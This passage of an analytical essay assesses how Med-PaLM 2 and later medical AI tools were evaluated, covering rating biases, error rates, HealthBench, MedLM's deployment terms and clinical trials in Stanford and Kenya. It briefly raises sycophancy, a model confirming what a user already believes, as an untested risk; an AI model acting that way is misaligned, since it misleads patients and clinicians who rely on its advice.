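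The latter seems doubtful in the ranking study. Raters chose which answer better showed knowledge recall, explained on the form as "mention of a relevant and/or correct fact". An answer twice as long will usually mention more facts, and Med-PaLM 2 won most often on this point, in 80.1% of pairs. A longer answer is also less likely to omit something important. Even on reading comprehension, raters preferred the model in 56.9% of pairs and the physician in only 9.6%, although it is hard to believe that so many physicians had trouble understanding short questions from the public. More likely, a rater who liked the fuller answer tended to favour it on several points at once, which makes winning on eight of nine points weaker evidence than it sounds.

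### Errors and hallucination

Med-PaLM 2 beat physicians on eight of the nine points. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, the only point on which a long answer was at an obvious disadvantage. In the first paper, clinicians found inappropriate or incorrect content in 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 18.7% of Med-PaLM's and 1.4% of those written by clinicians. The training that made Med-PaLM's answers safer and more complete than Flan-PaLM's seems to have made this problem slightly worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it taught the model to write in more detail, which reduced omissions but created more opportunities for error.

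The category behind Med-PaLM's 18.7% is too broad for the figure to be a rate of hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false or have no support. In the ranking study, raters chose which answer had more content that it shouldn't, "either because it is inaccurate or irrelevant". Both an invented drug dose and an accurate but irrelevant sentence about the anatomy of the nose would count. The percentage also counts an answer with one error the same as an answer with five, and includes only the errors that a rater noticed.

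Another item on the form asked physicians to look for signs that an answer recalled medical knowledge incorrectly, which excludes irrelevance. They found such signs in 17.1% of Med-PaLM's answers, 6.7% of Med-PaLM 2's and 5.0% of the physicians'. The gap between Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians was wider for inaccurate or irrelevant content, at 10.0% to 2.9%, so much of the excess may have been irrelevant rather than false. This reading is only plausible, because with 140 questions neither gap is statistically significant.

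Med-PaLM 2 did worse on the 240 adversarial questions, which Singhal and colleagues wrote to provoke harmful or biased answers on subjects such as suicide, drug use and racial disparities. Incorrect recall rose to 14.3% of ratings, and agreement with consensus fell to 76.9%. Both figures were still far better than Med-PaLM's. The researchers write in their discussion that raters preferred the model to physicians on both consumer and adversarial questions, but for the adversarial set they report only a comparison with Med-PaLM.

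### Chain of retrieval

The authors' remedy for unsupported statements appeared in the 2025 journal version. They call it chain of retrieval, and it has six steps:

1. Med-PaLM 2 writes a first answer.
2. It splits this answer into separate claims.
3. It writes search queries to check the claims.
4. Google Search finds relevant studies and websites.
5. The model summarizes each document.
6. Med-PaLM 2 writes a new answer from the question and the summaries.

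In the last step, the model is not given its first answer. Singhal and colleagues found this important because the model otherwise stayed too close to that answer, which it had written before looking anything up.

Chain of retrieval should help with claims that a quick search can refute. But the queries come from the first answer, so if the model overlooks a diagnosis there, it may never search for it. Nothing checks the final answer either, and the model can still misread a summary or add something the summaries don't contain. Singhal and his co-authors used the method only in their 20-question hospital pilot, so the ratings of consumer answers don't measure how well it works. In the pilot, they compared the results with doctors' answers but not with Med-PaLM 2's answers without searching.

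### Two sets of harm figures

Raters judged harm by imagining that somebody acted on an answer. They used a scale from no harm to death that was designed for reporting health care incidents. Singhal and colleagues warn that the scale may not be valid for written answers, and call the results "subjective estimates".

Even Medical Xpress' *Benchmarking AI's ability to answer medical questions* (2023), which *Nature*'s publisher supplied, gives the older harm figures of 5.8% and 6.5% instead of the article's 5.9% and 5.7%. The preprint contains both pairs, the first in the introduction and the second in the results. It also gives two values for Med-PaLM's agreement with consensus, 92.6% and 92.9%, so the introduction was probably based on a different run of the analysis. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues' *Publisher Correction* (2023), published two weeks after the article, corrected only misnumbered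 references.

One answer in 140 is 0.7 percentage points, so the discrepancy is about one answer. Neither pair shows a real difference between Med-PaLM and clinicians.

### HealthBench

Singhal's most substantial later response to these problems is *HealthBench*, a benchmark he published at OpenAI with Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025). It changes much of what critics of Med-PaLM could object to in the older ratings, though it was not a reply to them. It has 5,000 health conversations, many with several turns, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to create it. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, instead of judging which answer was better. An answer might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or lose points for a particular false statement. This makes it much clearer why an answer scored badly, and false statements no longer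 have to be counted in the same category as irrelevant ones.

An LLM, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. This allows thousands of answers to be graded, but it means one OpenAI model marks the work of others. The researchers therefore compared its verdicts with physicians' on a subset of the criteria, and compared individual physicians with their colleagues. They used the macro F1 score, on which 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 and did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. This is reassuring about GPT-4.1 as a grader, but less so about the physicians' judgments used as the standard, because physicians evidently disagreed quite often about whether an answer met a written criterion. The Med-PaLM 2 rankings could not have revealed such disagreement because only one rater judged each pair.

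Other objections also apply to HealthBench. Adding up points for everything an answer covers can again favour long answers, and the developer of the leading models again designed the test. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya and colleagues (2025) criticize HealthBench for relying on physicians' opinions rather than high-quality clinical evidence, which could build regional habits and personal quirks into the scores. They think this is especially risky in poorer countries, where local guidelines and common diseases may differ from those the physicians had in mind. Their objection applies more strongly to Med-PaLM 2, whose 15 raters had no written criteria for individual questions and had to rely on their own idea of the consensus.

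## From answering questions to caring for patients

The Med-PaLM papers use exam scores and physicians' ratings to evaluate the model's answers to prewritten questions. Good answers to such questions don't show that patients fare better. For an answer to improve someone's health, the person asking has to mention the facts that matter, the model has to respond well, a patient or clinician has to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and the treatment has to work. Critics complained that Google was promoting Med-PaLM 2 and letting hospitals test it before anyone had evidence that it improved patients' health.

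### Hospital tests and Senator Warner's letter

Google began testing Med-PaLM 2 with customers, including the Mayo Clinic, in April 2023, according to *Warner Urges Google to Protect Patients and Ensure Ethical Deployment* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023). In July the Wall Street Journal reported on the tests and quoted Greg Corrado, a senior research director at Google, who did not think the technology was ready to play a part in "my family's health care journey" (Shin, *Google wants its A.I. to transform health care next*, 2023).

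Four months earlier, Corrado and Matias had co-written the blog post that called Med-PaLM 2 "our expert-level medical LLM" and described Google's approach to health AI as "move slow and test things". Corrado was more hopeful about the future. He said that the software takes the places in health care where AI can be useful and "expands them by 10-fold", according to Inquirer Technology's *Google medical chatbot under hospital testing*. It is consistent to think a tool is promising but not ready. His remark about his family's care still fits badly with the label "expert-level", because most people would be glad to have an expert involved.

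Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, quoted Corrado in a letter of 8 August 2023 to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Warner (2023) worried that "premature deployment of unproven technology" could erode trust in medicine, worsen racial disparities in health and cause more errors in diagnosis and care. He also cited the one point on which physicians had ranked Med-PaLM 2 below their colleagues, inaccurate or irrelevant content. The letter contains 12 questions. Among other things, Warner wanted to know:

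- whether Google had tested the model for sycophancy, the tendency to confirm what a user already seems to believe
- what documentation and test results Google had given to hospitals
- whether the training data included protected health information, and whether Google kept or reused what hospitals typed in
- whether patients learned that AI was involved in their care and could opt out
- what Google did to stop clinicians from relying on the model too much
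- which hospitals had the model

The question about sycophancy points to a gap in the papers' evidence. Unlike a doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis, someone who asks how serious atrial fibrillation is gives no hint of a preferred answer. The ratings of answers to consumer questions therefore can't show whether Med-PaLM 2 would have contradicted a doctor who was wrong.

In his question about over-reliance, Warner quoted the researchers' call for "guardrails". He attributed the quotation to the publication announcing Med-PaLM 2, but it comes from the *Nature* paper on the first Med-PaLM.

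A Google spokesperson replied that the company was offering Med-PaLM 2 to a select group of organizations "for limited testing, to explore use cases and share feedback", and that these customers kept control of their data. The Hill's *Senator warns Google over AI use in hospitals* quotes the statement, which addresses the scale of the rollout and part of the privacy concern, but not sycophancy or patients' consent.

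Google had a fair point, since hospitals can't find out whether a model helps without trying it. But exploring uses and collecting feedback is not the same as comparing how patients fare with and without the model. The final Med-PaLM 2 paper, which came out 21 months after the hospital tests began, reports no such comparison and lists validation in real-world workflows as future work.

### Closed weights and MedLM

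Outside researchers could do little to supply the missing evidence, because Google did not release Med-PaLM 2's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Singhal and colleagues give three reasons: the safety implications of unmonitored medical use, intellectual property and commercial viability. Safety is a good reason not to let just anyone download the model, but a weaker reason to deny independent researchers monitored access for testing.

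The researchers published much of what others would need to repeat the tests on other models, including the question sets, the adversarial questions and the prompts. But unless Google gave them access, outsiders could not rerun the exam on which Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% or test the model on their own questions.

On 13 December 2023 Google released MedLM, a commercial family of models based on Med-PaLM 2, to approved customers. In Google Cloud's *MedLM model card*, the company repeated its "human expert level" claim but forbade customers to use MedLM for any diagnostic or therapeutic purpose or in direct patient care. They could use it to draft summaries for a professional to check and to answer professionals' questions for educational purposes, and they had to do their own safety evaluations.

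Regulators generally treat software sold for diagnosis as a medical device, and Google's terms exclude any use that would need their approval, so the ban is not an admission that MedLM gave bad advice. Still, a hospital could hardly take "expert level" as a reason to let the model advise on treatment when Google prohibited that use. The boundary was also unclear in practice, because Google recommended MedLM for drafting after-visit summaries, and a mistake in a summary could reach a patient if the clinician missed it.

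The model card answers some of Warner's questions. Google states that it trained MedLM partly on licensed private health data with identifying details removed, and that it never trains its models on customers' data. Its main safeguard against over-reliance is requiring a professional to review each draft. The card does not mention sycophancy or explain whether patients should be told.

Google Cloud's *MedLM models overview* adds that MedLM has no built-in ability to base its answers on authoritative medical sources or to account for changes in medical consensus. The model customers received therefore did not include chain of retrieval, the search method the researchers used in their most realistic test.

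Google seems to have since withdrawn MedLM. In *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, a thread on Google's customer forum, arthurbrenno asked how to access the models from a programming library. Another user, apparently a support agent, replied that MedLM was deprecated and that access would end on 29 September 2025. If it did, even former customers can no longer check the models' performance.

### Twenty questions from Stanford

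Singhal and colleagues took a step towards clinical use with a pilot that used questions from patients' care. In 2017 and 2018, specialists at Stanford Medicine could submit questions to a consultation service, where a team analysed de-identified patient records and wrote a report. The researchers started with 100 of these questions and removed those that nobody outside Stanford could answer, such as how often its doctors ordered a test. Three clinicians with no access to Med-PaLM 2 then chose 20 of the remaining 66.

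For each question, the researchers got an answer from Med-PaLM 2 with chain of retrieval, one from a generalist physician and one from a specialist in the relevant field. The physicians had no time limit and could look things up. One specialist and 11 generalists, none of whom had written the answers, then ranked the three answers by usefulness without knowing their sources.

Specialists preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while generalists were about evenly split. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. This comparison is more demanding than the one using consumer questions, because the questions reflect what doctors needed to know and the model is compared with specialists as well as generalists. But nobody used the new answers to treat a patient.

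The 65% figure in the paper's abstract is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Only one specialist rated each question, so 65% means 13 of 20 questions. If specialists had no real preference, one side or the other would win at least 13 of 20 about a quarter of the time by chance. Having 11 generalists rate each question makes their average opinion of these answers more reliable, but it doesn't make the 20 questions more representative of medicine.

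The researchers also asked whether each answer contained anything "so incorrect as to cause patient harm". For the generalists, they counted an answer as harmless if more than 80% of the 11 raters (at least nine) agreed.

| Answers judged harmless, out of 20 | Med-PaLM 2 | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 11 generalists (over 80% agreement) | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| By one specialist | 17 | 19 | 18 |

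In the abstract, Singhal and colleagues write that both groups rated Med-PaLM 2 "to be as safe as physician answers", but twenty questions are too few to establish that. Specialists flagged three of the model's answers (15%) and one of the generalists' (5%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38% for the model and from almost zero to 25% for the generalists. The results are compatible with equal safety, but also with a model that gives harmful answers several times as often as a generalist. A study would need roughly 140 answers from each source to distinguish reliably between true rates of 15% and 5%.

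The researchers are more careful in the body of the paper, where they conclude only that the results "do not suggest a substantial difference" and describe the study as a pilot. They also acknowledge that harm is hard to judge. The generalists flagged more answers by specialists than by anyone else, which could mean that the specialists made mistakes or that the generalists didn't recognize good specialist advice.

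### When the public asks the questions

Singhal and colleagues concede that they "did not consider multiturn dialog". Unlike a fixed question, a conversation has the added difficulty that the user must decide what to tell the model and how to interpret its replies.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, measured how much this matters in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They did not test Med-PaLM.

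When given the situations directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Some users left out important details, and others did not follow a correct suggestion.

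The participants were not ill, and people may take more care in describing their own symptoms than ones they have been given. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. But the experiment directly supports the objection, because the same models lost most of their advantage on the same medical situations when a person acted as an intermediary.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Singhal addressed the problem most directly in a study he co-authored at OpenAI with Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. The study tested AI Consult, a tool that Penda built on an OpenAI model, not Med-PaLM. AI Consult checks what a clinician enters during a visit and warns of possible errors. OpenAI reports that across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

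OpenAI described a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them (reposted by Patient Safety Learning, 2025). OpenAI thus accepted the critics' point that a capable model is not enough. But it worried mainly that adoption was too slow, whereas Warner feared that it was too fast.

The result is much closer to patient care than a rating of an answer to a consumer's question, because the clinicians were treating real patients. However, the company that supplied the model and the company that used it ran the study together. The study also measured errors that physicians found when reviewing the visits, and a correct decision does not always change what happens to the patient.

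A larger group of researchers then tested AI Consult 2.0, which used GPT-4o, in a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The team included researchers from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust programme in Nairobi, the University of Birmingham and PATH, a global health organization that sponsored the trial. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or the decision to publish. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

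The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often provide primary care in Kenya, to work with or without AI Consult. The tool automatically read the clinicians' notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which they could ignore. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failures included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

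Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the AI group. But the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The adjusted result favours the group with slightly more failures, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at Pipeline the AI group had 90 and the control group 585. If some clinics have more failures than others whatever tool their staff use, the raw percentages are misleading. The adjusted estimate amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

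The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that comments on notes. If 16% fewer diagnostic errors, as in the earlier study, led to 16% fewer treatment failures, the rate would fall from 2% to about 1.7%. Under the trial's assumptions, detecting that reliably would take more than 80,000 patients. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the earlier study. It makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

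Individual patients may well have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a sign of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A few such cases could be undetectable in a comparison of 2.2% with 2.0%.

The researchers did find clear improvements in the clinicians' notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the AI group had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham based its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, on results of this kind. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care. The researchers found no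 significant improvement in antibiotic treatment of fever, diagnosis of high blood pressure or patient satisfaction.

They write in the abstract that the AI assistance "was safe". They found no serious harm caused by the tool, and 14 patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. As they explain later in the paper, these numbers are too small to show that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. Serious events are so rare in primary care that even this trial, with thousands of patients, had the same problem as the Stanford pilot.

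Good advice may not have led to better results partly because clinicians often did not follow it fully. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, the expert panel judged 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought their decision on whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6%. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but that alone would not make clinicians follow it.
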